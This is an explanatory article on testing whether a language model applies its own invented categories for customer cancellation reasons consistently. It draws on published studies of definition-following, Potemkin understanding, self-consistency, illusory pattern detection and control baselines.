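| Codebook with the elephant rule | Declining value | Other |

A model that ignores the rule will still get three of the four labels right, so the tester should count a message as a pass only if all four are correct. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 (8B) both did poorly by this standard.

The rule is deliberately silly, and spotting an elephant takes less judgement than applying a real exclusion. The company can also reverse one of its own rules, so that customers who object to the fee because they have stopped using the app count under "price". It would also have to change the definition of "price", which currently requires that the customer still wants the service. The unused-app message should then move to "price", while a message that says only "I've lost my job" should stay under "life change". If the unused-app message keeps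 the same label under both versions, the model isn't applying the rule.

There is some evidence that models respond to changes like this. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine models use definitions taken from other projects to label toxic comments. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on somebody's race, religion or other identity, led the models to flag too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Broad definitions led them to flag too many, by 9 to 13 points.

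The models used the definitions to some extent, but the correct definition improved accuracy by only about 2 points over the name alone. Extra instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the mistakes that models made without them. The models' stated confidence stayed at roughly 85% to 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so asking a model how sure it is won't reveal that it is applying the wrong rule.

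### What is known about newer models

Most of these experiments used models far behind the current ones, and the evidence on newer models comes from somewhat different tasks. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave three models seven logic questions that redefined standard terms. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each got six right, and Gemini 3 Pro got five. Claude missed one because it rejected a redefinition of "NAND", a standard logic operation, and used the normal meaning. ChatGPT accepted that redefinition but ignored a different one. Seven questions are too few to rank the models, and logic symbols have much more fixed meanings than "friction" does. The results still show that newer models can revert to a familiar meaning when the prompt gives another.

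*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) is closer to the company's task, because it tests models that judge behaviour against a written policy. The models, which included GPT-5.4-mini and a Claude Haiku model, responded strongly when the policy became stricter or more lenient. But they also changed some verdicts when the policy's wording changed but its meaning didn't. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another.

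A good result on someone else's codebook is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow the company's. The company should run the probes with its own categories and the model it plans to use. It could also add a version of the codebook that rewords each definition without changing its meaning.

Suppose that two normal runs agree on 88% of the company's messages and the placeholder labels match the normal ones on 85%. If the boundary cases also change category when the company reverses a rule, the model is relying heavily on the definitions, and the framework explains some of the agreement in the earlier tests. If the placeholder labels match on only 50% and the boundary cases don't change, the company's chart would mostly show which of five familiar words the model associates with each message, so the company shouldn't present it as a count of customers who meet its definitions.

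## Asking the model to produce examples and then judge them

The tests described so far use messages that customers wrote. The company can also have the model write messages to fit its categories, then have fresh sessions of the same model sort them. If one session writes a message as an example of friction and another files it under loss of trust, the model has applied its framework inconsistently. Generator-evaluator consistency is the share of these messages that the sorting sessions put in the category they were written to fit.

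This also gets round the shortage of rare cases, since the model can write fifty life changes on request.

### Writing the messages

One session gets the frozen codebook and writes three kinds of message for each category. Members fit the category. Near misses look as if they fit, but the codebook puts them elsewhere. Non-members clearly don't fit. For price, they might be:

| Kind | Message | Intended label |
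|---|---|---|
| Member | "I love the app, but I've found one that does the same for half the money." | Price |
| Near miss | "I've just been made redundant, so £15 a month is out of the question." | Life change |
| Non-member | "It logs me out every morning and I'm sick of typing my password." | Friction |

The near misses are the most useful examples because the model can't judge them from the everyday meanings of the names alone. The first two customers both complain about money, and only the exclusion rule separates them.

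The prompt should tell the model not to use the category names, copy the codebook's examples or hint at the answer. The tester keeps the intended labels in a separate file, shuffles the messages and sends each one to a new session along with the codebook. Nothing in the session should show who wrote the message or why. The session picks from the full list of labels, as it would for a real message.

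A model will tend to write typical cases unless the prompt asks for less typical ones. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that a model asked for a noble gas is unlikely to name helium and oganesson equally often, though both are correct. How often a model produces an answer depends on how common the answer is as well as on whether the model would accept it. If asked for life changes, the model might write about lost jobs and house moves every time and never about retirement, so a perfect score wouldn't show whether it applies its framework consistently to retirement. The tester can reduce this problem by asking for particular circumstances, lengths and tones, spreading the writing over several sessions and deleting near-duplicates.

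### Correcting for chance

Some matches will happen by luck. The formula used for kappa, (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), corrects for this, but chance here depends on the number of possible answers, not on how often the sessions use each label.

Suppose the model writes 100 messages and, in the judging sessions, gives 86 of them the intended label. The codebook has seven labels (the five categories, "other" and "no reason given"), so random guessing would match one time in seven, or about 14%. The corrected score is (0.86 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14), or 0.84. If the model had instead answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether each message was an example of price, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The corrected score for the same 86% would then be (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.72.

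The yes-or-no version assumes that a session that was guessing would answer yes half the time. This is a serious weakness, because a model may tend to agree with whatever it is asked. If it answers yes 90% of the time regardless of the message, and every message is a member, it will match the intended answer 90% of the time and get a corrected score of 0.80.

The remedy is to make half the messages near misses, for which the right answer is no. A model that says yes to 90% of both members and near misses would then be right on 90% of the members and 10% of the near misses, or 50% overall, which gives a corrected score of zero. With equal numbers of each, the corrected score is the share of members that get a yes minus the share of near misses that get a yes. A model that says yes to 95% of its members and 40% of its near misses scores 0.55.

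### Rules that GPT-4 could write but not apply

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on the gap between stating a rule and using it. GPT-4 received four sets of puzzles, each with a hidden rule. In one set, MiniSCAN, the model had to work out how commands in made-up words translate into sequences of colours, so that "dax" might mean red.

GPT-4 proposed five rules at a time, and a symbolic interpreter (a conventional computer program) applied each rule to the examples GPT-4 had seen. GPT-4 then got a list of the best rule's mistakes and tried again, for up to three rounds. Finally, the researchers applied the winning rule to new examples, once with the interpreter and once with GPT-4 itself.

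| Puzzles | New examples right: program | New examples right: GPT-4 | Puzzles with every new example right: program | Puzzles with every new example right: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects switch on a machine | 82.5% | 77.8% | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| Made-up words (MiniSCAN) | 93.3% | 67.6% | 85.0% | 0% |
| Changes to lists of numbers | 71.2% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| Changes to small coloured grids | 18.7% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

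The fall from 85% to zero on MiniSCAN is the largest gap, but the all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates it. Each puzzle had ten new examples, and a solver that gets 67.6% of examples right would get all ten right only about 2% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The gap of 26 percentage points on single examples is a fairer measure and still large. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step didn't close it.

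GPT-4 is an old model, and a program that makes no mistakes is a demanding standard. The experiment's rules also took many exact steps to apply, and simpler rules gave better results. Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, had models predict the output of functions such as $20x - 13$. GPT-4-turbo was right 30% of the time when given only examples and 96% of the time when also given the correct formula. On a made-up language of colours much like MiniSCAN, however, it did better with rules it had worked out itself than with the correct ones, even though its own were sometimes wrong. Most of the models they tested also made little use of a word list and grammar notes for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers.

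A rule such as "exclude customers who can't afford the fee after losing a job" is more like the formula than the grammar, so the company's model should be able to follow it. If it can't, the wording of the rule is a natural first thing to check.

### Potemkin understanding

The researchers behind *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* moved from puzzles to named concepts. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first defined the concepts, with the 94.2% success rate mentioned earlier. The researchers then looked at how well the models used the concepts they had defined correctly:

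- Classifying: the model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The reported failure rate was 0.55.
- Generating: the model produced an instance that met extra conditions, such as a game with a set number of players. It failed at a rate of 0.40.
- Editing: the model changed an example, or filled in a gap, so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The failure rate was again 0.40.

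In one example from "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models", GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and when asked, it said that the two words don't rhyme. The paper calls this a potemkin, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to imperial Russia. It argues that nobody who could explain the scheme would give this combination of answers.

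The 0.55 means that models got about 27.5% of the classification questions wrong. The researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 stands for chance, since guessing would get half the questions wrong. The result equals 1 minus the chance-corrected score described earlier, which is 0.45 when 72.5% of answers are correct.

They also ran a separate, automated test that is close to the one the company would run. A model wrote either an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then judged in a new query whether it was an instance. What they call the incoherence score is double the share of mismatches. It averaged 0.22, but GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, so both contradicted themselves in almost a third of cases. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering, did far better, scoring 0.03 and 0.04. Because the test included non-instances, a model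 couldn't get a good score by always answering yes.

In another automated test, the models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Gemini 2.0 judged its own answers poorly (0.86, close to chance), although it recognised nearly all its own examples (an incoherence score of 0.09).

### Objections to the Potemkin study

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, raises several objections. The most important is that the study treats a correct definition as good evidence that a person understands a concept, although students often memorise definitions they can't use. Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't tell how unusual the gap is between models' ability to define concepts and their ability to use them. The researchers also tried a stricter test, which required up to four correct classifications as well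 as a definition before crediting a model with the concept, and the model's later performance improved only modestly. This strengthens the finding about models but doesn't show how people would compare.

The post's author also complains that doubling the error rates makes them look worse and makes them harder to read. The doubled rates are easy to misread, although the correction is standard. To undo it, the author halves all three failure rates. But the researchers describe doubling only the classification rate in that set, so the 0.40 figures for generating and editing should stand.

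Another complaint is that the psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. This seems less serious, since behavioural scientists labelled the examples and psychology was only one of three subjects. The author views the incoherence test more favourably. That test is the part of the study that matters most here, because the company needs to know whether the model's labels mean the same thing from one session to the next, rather than whether people would make the same mistakes.

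The meaning of "understanding" is also in dispute. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that many mechanisms of uneven quality combine to produce a model's answers, so a model that fails at one task may still have relied on sound mechanisms when it succeeded at another.

### Ten newer models and the consistency dilemma

Marina Mancoridis, who led the Potemkin study, later built a larger set of tests with Zoë Hitzig for *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026). They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read questions from existing exams and benchmarks and named the concept behind each one, such as Bayes' rule. This produced 491 concepts and 3,951 test instances. In each instance, a model had to write something with a required property and then judge whether its own answer had that property.

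Two of the twelve tests involved rewriting multiple-choice questions. In one, the model changed a question so that every original answer became wrong, added "none of the above", and then had to choose that option when it answered the new question. The other ten used yes-or-no judgements. Their average scores, corrected for chance, were:

| What the model wrote | Average score |
|---|---|
| An example with at least one false attribute | 0.91 |
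| A valid example of the concept | 0.89 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 0.79 |
| An example with only true attributes | 0.78 |
| A list of properties of the concept | 0.77 |
| An invalid example of the concept | 0.67 |
| A right answer with right reasoning | 0.66 |
| A list of valid examples | 0.60 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | 0.58 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | −0.08 |

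The models were good at recognising their own single examples, which is the test closest to the company's. They were slightly worse than chance at recognising reasoning they had deliberately left incomplete. But a model could score low on this test without judging badly, because it would also count as inconsistent if it failed to leave out anything important and then correctly called its reasoning complete.

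In all ten of these tests, "yes" was the consistent answer. Even for an invalid example, the question was whether the text was "an invalid example of the concept". A model that said yes to everything would have scored perfectly on every row of the table. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating a tendency to say yes from real consistency needs more work.

Comparing opposite tests partly separates them. Mistral Large accepted 82% of its own valid examples, but it rejected only 28% of its invalid ones, leaving 72% that it did not reject. The difference between 82% and 72% gives a balanced score of 0.10. For all ten models together, the same calculation gives 0.78.

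Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a different problem, confirming only 39% of the time that an example had all the attributes it had listed, for a corrected score of −0.23. When it had deliberately included a false attribute, it always noticed that something was wrong. Its judging seems more strict than confused, since a judge that found fault with every list would fail the first test and get a perfect score on the second. Gemini 2.5 was also strict in one of the printed cases. It offered the six-yard line at a football stadium as an example, described it as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, and then denied that the line had all these attributes.

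Scores depend heavily on the design of the test. GPT-4o had one of the worst incoherence scores in the Potemkin study but came close to a perfect score on several of these tests. These tests used different concepts and different questions, and answering yes always earned credit.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then asked whether consistent models are more reliable. They used 215 physician-confirmed mistakes that AI models had made in simulated medical conversations. In one, a patient with heart disease mentioned chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model discussed anxiety first and gave emergency advice only as a precaution. For 49 medical concepts, they compared how often each model repeated the known mistakes with its consistency on the same concepts.

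The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for each model's score on medical exam questions. Their estimate implies that a model with a consistency score 0.2 higher than another's has about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake, with a wide margin of error from about 1% to 54%. They call this the consistency dilemma: people who build automated systems want a model that agrees with itself, but such a model may also be more prone to known errors.

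There are good reasons to treat this result cautiously. The link appears only in comparisons between models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict how often the model made mistakes about that concept. The finding therefore rests on about ten models, which also differ in age, size and training, and any of these differences could produce the link. The study was observational, so it didn't test whether making a model more consistent increases its mistakes. Leaving out the test of incomplete reasoning cut the estimate by 45%, and it was then no longer distinguishable from zero under the stricter of the two main calculations.

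A tendency to agree might explain part of the link, although the study didn't test this. A model that tends to answer yes would score well on ten of the twelve tests, and it might also agree with a patient who suggests that chest tightness is only anxiety. Whatever the cause, a model can be consistently wrong, so a high score on this kind of test is a poor reason for the company to prefer one model to another.

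### Harder near misses

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the Potemkin approach to coloured-grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test of abstract reasoning. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a few examples of one grid changing into another. The models then had to use the hidden rule in five ways: write it as a program, judge new pairs of grids, make a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a result.

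On the standard task of producing the next grid, the models solved between 63% and 89% of the 400 public puzzles. They passed all five of the other tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Some of that drop is expected, because a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time. The drop may also overstate the inconsistency, because every task began in a new session. A model that had written the correct program in one session had to work out the rule again in the next.

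When a model's program was correct but its answer to another task was wrong, the answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. Beger and colleagues take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. The percentage adds little, since a wrong answer must contradict a program that is right in every case. The 21.1% presumably comes from programs that passed the checks but were wrong about some grids. The mistakes do show that a model can write a rule correctly and later misapply it.

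Their results on judging pairs are of more practical use to the company. The researchers made faulty pairs in several ways, some from people's mistakes and others by computer. On 50 new puzzles, the models wrongly accepted 47% to 71% of the faulty pairs that came from people, but at most 23% of those from a program with a slightly altered rule. People's mistakes often come from a related but wrong reading of the rule, which makes them much harder to spot than random errors.

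The model's own near misses may be too easy. Beger and colleagues noticed that models often made the simplest valid pair they could. The company should therefore have employees write some of the near misses. It can also collect real messages that people mislabelled in earlier tests, as long as nobody has used them to revise the codebook.

A bias toward answering "invalid" can also inflate a model's score. In their study, a model passed the judging task only if it was right about all five pairs it saw, and most pairs were faulty. A model that always answered "invalid" would have passed 16% of the new puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 19% and MiniMax M2.5 passed 14%, so neither result is good evidence of skill. Before running its own test, the company can work out what a model would score by giving the same answer every time.

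A handful of examples per category isn't enough to test consistency. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and tested it on ten new versions of each. It failed at least one new version of 15 of the 20 puzzles.

### When there is no answer key

Most of these experiments used established concepts, such as the haiku, or rules that a program could check, such as those for a grid. The model invented "declining value", so there is no textbook definition for deciding whether a message belongs in that category. The 94.2% figure for correct definitions therefore has no counterpart in an invented framework. The only standard is the codebook, which may not cover a given message.

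The company's test is easier than the published ones in one respect, because its sessions get the same codebook for writing and judging. In the incoherence test and the tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig, the judging prompt named the concept without defining it, so the model had to rely on what it already associated with the name. If the company's sessions still disagree often, a missing definition can't be the cause, though an unclear one could be.

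A mismatch has three likely causes, and the tester has to read the messages to tell which one applies. For instance, the model might write "I only used it on my commute, and the fee isn't worth it now that I work from home" as an example of its "price" category, then label the same message "declining value" in a fresh session.

- The writing may be at fault. The codebook sends customers who object to the fee because they have stopped using the service to declining value, so if this customer has stopped, the message was never a good example of price.
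- The judging may be at fault. If the message had said that she still used the app every day and wanted to keep it, declining value would be a plain mistake.
- The codebook may be at fault. Working from home is a change in her circumstances, so life change fits too, and the codebook has no rule for choosing between it and declining value.

If several more fresh sessions all reject the intended label, the first session probably wrote a bad example. If they disagree with each other, the boundary probably needs a rule. Neither result is conclusive, since every session could misread the codebook in the same way.

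Matches need checking as well. A model might write a stereotyped complaint about price in one session and recognise the stereotype in another, without using the definition in either. The names-only probe can test for this. If sessions given only the category names match the intended labels as often as sessions given the full codebook, the messages are too easy to show whether the definitions work. The codebook should make the most difference on near misses, such as the customer who has been made redundant.

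The other models and the employees from the earlier comparison should also label the messages without seeing the intended labels. If fresh sessions of the model match 95% of the intended labels but employees with the same codebook match only 60%, either the model is relying on something that isn't in the codebook or the employees are reading the rules differently.

Scores on generated messages should go in a separate column from scores on real ones. Customers ramble, contradict themselves and give two reasons at once, while a model asked to write an example of friction will usually write about friction. If the model assigns 95% of its own examples to the intended category but two runs agree on only 70% of real messages, the categories fit the generated messages better than the real ones.

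## Inventing the framework again, and from material with no structure

The tests so far all take one framework as given. But the company got these five categories from a single request to one model, and a second request might have produced five others that employees could apply just as consistently. The company can check this by repeating the request.

The company repeats its original request in new sessions, none of which sees the first framework. Some sessions get the same batch of old messages, some get a different batch from the same months, and some use another developer's model. Changing one thing at a time makes differences easier to explain. If two sessions with the same model and messages already produce different categories, the choice of messages can't be the reason.

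The prompt should also fix the number of categories, because finer groupings are harder to reproduce. In *Clozing the Gap* (2026), five runs of a conventional clustering program on the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, produced less similar groupings as the number of groups rose.

### Comparing the groups, not the names

Category names are a poor basis for comparing two frameworks. "Price" and "affordability" may cover the same customers, while "friction" might include rude support staff in one framework and only software faults in another.

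Nakashima and colleagues compared the category names in their five models' taxonomies with those in the human ones, giving partial credit for similar wording. The TnT-LLM taxonomies scored between 0.874 and 0.898 out of 1, whichever model wrote them. These scores may overstate how stable the taxonomies are, because the measure doesn't take into account which bug reports or build logs belong in each category. It also doesn't penalise extra categories, so a long list has more chances to match.

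In *Position*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) review 56 studies that used language models to find themes in text. Another problem, they note, is that one of a model's themes can correspond to several human themes, and some themes have no counterpart. They recommend repeating the analysis with other random seeds or resampled data, then comparing how each run sorts the material.

For the company, this means writing up each new framework as a codebook and having the model label the same 200 held-out messages with it. The question is then which messages end up together. Here are six messages under two frameworks:

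| Message | First framework | Second framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price | Money |
| 2 | Price | Money |
| 3 | Price | Product problems |
| 4 | Friction | Product problems |
| 5 | Friction | Product problems |
| 6 | Friction | Product problems |

The adjusted Rand index works on pairs of messages, and six messages make 15 pairs. The first framework puts 6 pairs together (three pairs in each group), and the second puts 7 together (one under money and six under product problems). Both frameworks put the same 4 pairs together: messages 1 and 2, and the three pairs among messages 4, 5 and 6.

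Some of that overlap would happen by chance. If somebody dealt out the second framework's labels at random, the expected number of shared pairs would be 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. The formula takes the average of 6 and 7, which is 6.5, as the ceiling. As with kappa, the index is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{4 - 2.8}{6.5 - 2.8} \approx 0.32$$

The index is 1 if the groups are identical, whatever their names, and averages 0 for random groups. With only six messages, a score of 0.32 means very little, because assigning messages to groups at random would produce it 40% of the time. The company has 200 messages, so chance matters much less, but it can still shuffle the labels a few thousand times to see what scores chance produces.

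Adjusted mutual information is a common alternative. It measures how much a message's group in one framework reveals about its group in the other:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\max(H_1, H_2) - E[I]}$$

$I$ is the information the two groupings share, $E[I]$ is the amount they would share by chance, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ measure how uncertain a message's group is in each framework. This measure is 0.34 for the six messages, so the choice between the two measures makes little difference here.

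*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare a researcher's themes with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both had analysed interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a smart speaker as sources of support. The score was 0.231 for the main themes and 0.225 for the subthemes. Shuffling Claude's labels 100,000 times gave scores centred on zero, so the real match was well above chance but far below 1.

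The researcher's "sensitivity to disability needs" and Claude's "negotiating risks, limitations and social concerns" matched most closely, though few people would have paired them from their names alone. Only one person did the human analysis, so we can't tell whether a second person would have matched the first more closely than Claude did.

The company's repeated runs can again serve as a baseline. Suppose two runs with the original codebook have an adjusted Rand index of 0.75. If two separately invented frameworks score 0.70, the model has found nearly the same groups twice. If they score 0.25, the five categories are one of several ways the model might have divided the customers, and the company's chart depends on which one the model happened to produce.

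Tabulating one framework's labels against the other's shows where they differ. A framework that splits "friction" into "bugs" and "hard to use" will lower the index without contradicting the original. A high index is also ambiguous, because models may apply the same stock categories to any batch of cancellation messages. Using other developers' models checks for this better than running new sessions of the same model, though those models also share much of their training.

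### A taxonomy that two models discovered

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) ran a test of this kind on a taxonomy of reasoning errors. They had ten models answer questions about supplied texts step by step. One of the ten, Qwen3.5-27B, then criticised all the models' steps in its own words and flagged more than 30,000 as faulty. A program grouped similar criticisms into 138 clusters, Qwen named them, and the researchers merged them into categories by hand. Most of the logical errors fell into one huge cluster, so the researchers repeated the procedure on logical errors alone. They ended up with four categories for mishandled facts and four for faulty logic.

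The categories might have reflected only Qwen's way of describing errors. To test this, the researchers had Gemma-4-31B, a model from a different developer, criticise the same steps, and a program assigned each criticism to the nearest of Qwen's clusters. They then repeated the discovery from scratch, with Gemma writing the criticisms and naming the new clusters, and people merging them.

| Category | Qwen | Gemma, mapped to Qwen's clusters | Gemma, from scratch |
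|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | | | |
| Groundedness violation (no source supports the claim) | 39.5% | 42.5% | 40.2% |
| Confusion (a fact attached to the wrong thing) | 47.2% | 44.2% | 38.5% |
| Evidence neglect (information overlooked) | 6.9% | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Contradiction (the text states the opposite) | 5.4% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| **Logic** | | | |
| Rule violation (a stated condition broken) | 27.4% | 26.2% | 21.1% |
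| Reversed reasoning (a logical relation turned round) | 25.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Overreaching claim (more than the premises support) | 23.8% | 28.4% | 30.3% |
| Wrong argument reading (the argument's claim mistaken) | 21.7% | 25.7% | 29.1% |

Discovering the categories from scratch produced the same eight, which is fairly good evidence that they weren't peculiar to Qwen. The mapping is weaker evidence because it assigns every criticism to its nearest cluster, so it can't reveal a new category. Gemma's criticisms had an average similarity of 0.849 to the centre of the nearest cluster, but Pham and colleagues give no comparison figure for unrelated criticisms.

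The categories' shares were less stable. Reversed reasoning fell by almost half in the mapping. In the researchers' figures, it dropped from second place to last among the logic categories, and overreaching claims rose from third to first, although the researchers write that the ranking stayed the same. A developer who wanted to fix the most common error first would choose a different error depending on the model.

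The people who merged the clusters also had a lot of freedom. In the original discovery, a cluster called "False Negatives on Explicit Context" was merged into evidence neglect. In the repeat, one called "False Negative Context Claim" was merged into wrong argument reading and made up nearly two-thirds of that category. The two clusters may contain different errors, since one category concerns facts and the other logic. Still, the result would be more convincing if the people merging Gemma's clusters had never seen the original categories.

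Similar shares also don't show that the two models put the same errors in each category. Since Gemma criticised the same steps as Qwen, the researchers could have checked this by calculating an adjusted Rand index for the steps that both models flagged.

### Finding rules in random numbers

A model that keeps producing the same categories might do so whether or not the material supports them. Giving the model material that has no patterns is one way to learn how readily it finds them.

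*The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025) tested how models explain number series, including random ones. The title refers to Francis Bacon's observation in 1620 that people tend to suppose more order in the world than they find. The researchers showed five models the start of each of 724 series and asked them to explain its regularity in one sentence. Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding the same number each time. A hundred were random, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49. OpenAI's o3 model judged the answers. For a random series, it could accept either a rule that fitted the numbers or a statement that the series was random.

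The models explained every arithmetic series correctly, but on average only 26.8% of their answers about random series were acceptable. The rest were rules that didn't fit the numbers. Some of the rules from o3 and o4-mini involved atomic numbers, tarot cards or telephone country codes.

The prompt caused some of the unacceptable answers, because a request to explain "the regularity" implies that there is one. In a second version, the researchers added that the model could call the series random if it found no significant regularity, and acceptable answers rose to 78.0%. The table shows how often each model called a random series random.

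| Model | Original prompt | Prompt that allows "random" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 83% |
| o3 | 28% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |
| Average | 12.8% | 75.8% |

With this permission, the models did as well as before or slightly better on the series with simple rules. But they also began to call some near-patterns random. When one number in a regular series was off by 1, they had never done this under the original prompt, but they did it between 7% and 20% of the time under the new one, depending on the kind of series. Ishikawa and colleagues count these answers as correct, although such a series still has a lot of order.

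They also report that o3 accepted only 52 of its own 100 answers about random series, and conclude that it offered rules it could recognise as false. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the judging prompt included how the series were generated, information o3 didn't have when it answered.

These models date from early 2025, but newer ones still infer connections too readily. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and 100 people on two ambiguous stories, one of them about a surge of emails and a promotion decision. The models and people rated how strongly the events were connected on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24, close to the 6.98 it gave when the stories included direct evidence of a connection. It did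 respond to evidence, since it gave only 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection. Asking the models to reason step by step roughly halved their distance from the human average.

In another task, the models and people read statements about two communities of animals and chose a teammate from one. The ratio of good to bad behaviour was the same for both, but one community had twice as many statements. People chose the community with fewer statements 46% of the time, and the models 15%. The models' preference is less clearly a mistake here, because a cautious chooser might prefer the longer record. However, Mai and colleagues retested four of the models after making the longer record slightly worse, and all four still usually chose that community.

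The company's original question, why customers cancel, also implies that the messages contain an answer. The company should repeat the request, adding that the model may report finding no clear groups.

### Building a control framework

Random numbers are very different from cancellation messages, so the company should also test the model on its own material. A control framework is one that the tester deliberately builds from random groups, to see what scores arise without real structure:

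1. The tester takes 200 old messages and deals them at random into five groups of 40.
2. The model sees 20 messages from each group and writes a codebook with a name and definition for each group. The other 20 stay hidden.
3. Fresh sessions use this codebook to label the 100 hidden messages, in at least two full runs.
4. The tester calculates the agreement between runs, and also the recovery, which is the share of hidden messages that the runs put back in their original groups.

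The model should see all five groups together. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) warns that a model labelling one group at a time may write a label that suits the group but is too vague to distinguish it from the others.

For a fair comparison, the real framework needs the same treatment. The model sorts a larger batch of old messages into its five categories, and the tester takes 40 from each and removes the names. A fresh session then writes names and definitions from 20 of them, and the other 20 stay hidden. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

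| | Agreement between runs (kappa) | Recovery of the original groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real framework | 0.82 | 61% |
| Control framework | 0.80 | 22% |
| Chance | 0 | 20% |

Agreement between runs is almost as high for the control as for the real framework, although the control's groups are meaningless. For example, if three customers in one random group mention their children, the model might call the group "family pressures", and every run would then file messages about children there. The runs agree because the definition is clear. But the group's hidden members mention children no more often than anyone else does, so applying the definition doesn't identify them.

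The control's recovery of 22% is no better than guessing, since the margin of error for 100 messages is about 8 percentage points. This was predictable, because random groups have nothing in common for a definition to capture. A figure well above 20% would point to a mistake in the set-up, such as splitting the messages by date instead of shuffling them. The control's agreement is much harder to predict, and measuring it is the main reason to run the test. If the control had scored 0.45, the real framework's 0.82 would be more impressive.

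A single random deal can produce an unusually easy or difficult set of groups, so several controls are better than one. The tester should also try a prompt that lets the model answer that a group has nothing in common. If the model still names random groups as readily as real ones, a name for a real group is poor evidence that the group has a common theme.

No published study seems to have run this full control on taxonomies that a language model invented. The closest is a genetics study, *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2024), in which five models named the biological process that a set of genes carries out. Some sets came from an established database, some were random, and some were half and half. The researchers prompted the models to answer "System of unrelated proteins", with a confidence of zero, if they found no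 main process.

GPT-4 gave no name to 87% of the random sets, but named 98% of the real ones with medium or high confidence. The standard statistical method performed similarly on the random sets, finding nothing significant in 85% of them. Gemini Pro and Mixtral named random sets with confidence much more often than GPT-4 did.

All these models are old, but the study shows that a model can reject a meaningless group when the prompt allows it. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the names could be used to identify other members of the same sets, so the study has no equivalent of the recovery score.

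### High scores from untrained networks

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models face a similar problem. They use a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each active on only some pieces of text. A language model reads text where a feature is active and describes what the feature seems to respond to, such as legal terms. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the feature's interpretability score.

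Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on networks whose learned weights they had replaced with random ones. In many settings, these networks scored about as well as trained ones, and the gap was narrower for larger networks. Scores fell to around chance when the researchers gave a trained network random noise instead of words.

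The descriptions of the random networks' features were correct. Text has patterns, and some of them probably survive even in a network that has learned nothing. The random networks' features tended to respond to one word or a few particular words, which is easy to describe but reveals nothing about what a network has learned. In trained networks, features in the later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score can't establish that autoencoders find anything of interest in trained networks, though they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing. They recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks.

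The company's 61% recovery could also come from something trivial, such as message length. An extra control that groups messages by length would show how much recovery is possible when the groups are real but useless.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. A version with parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and tested whether autoencoders could find them. Four designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

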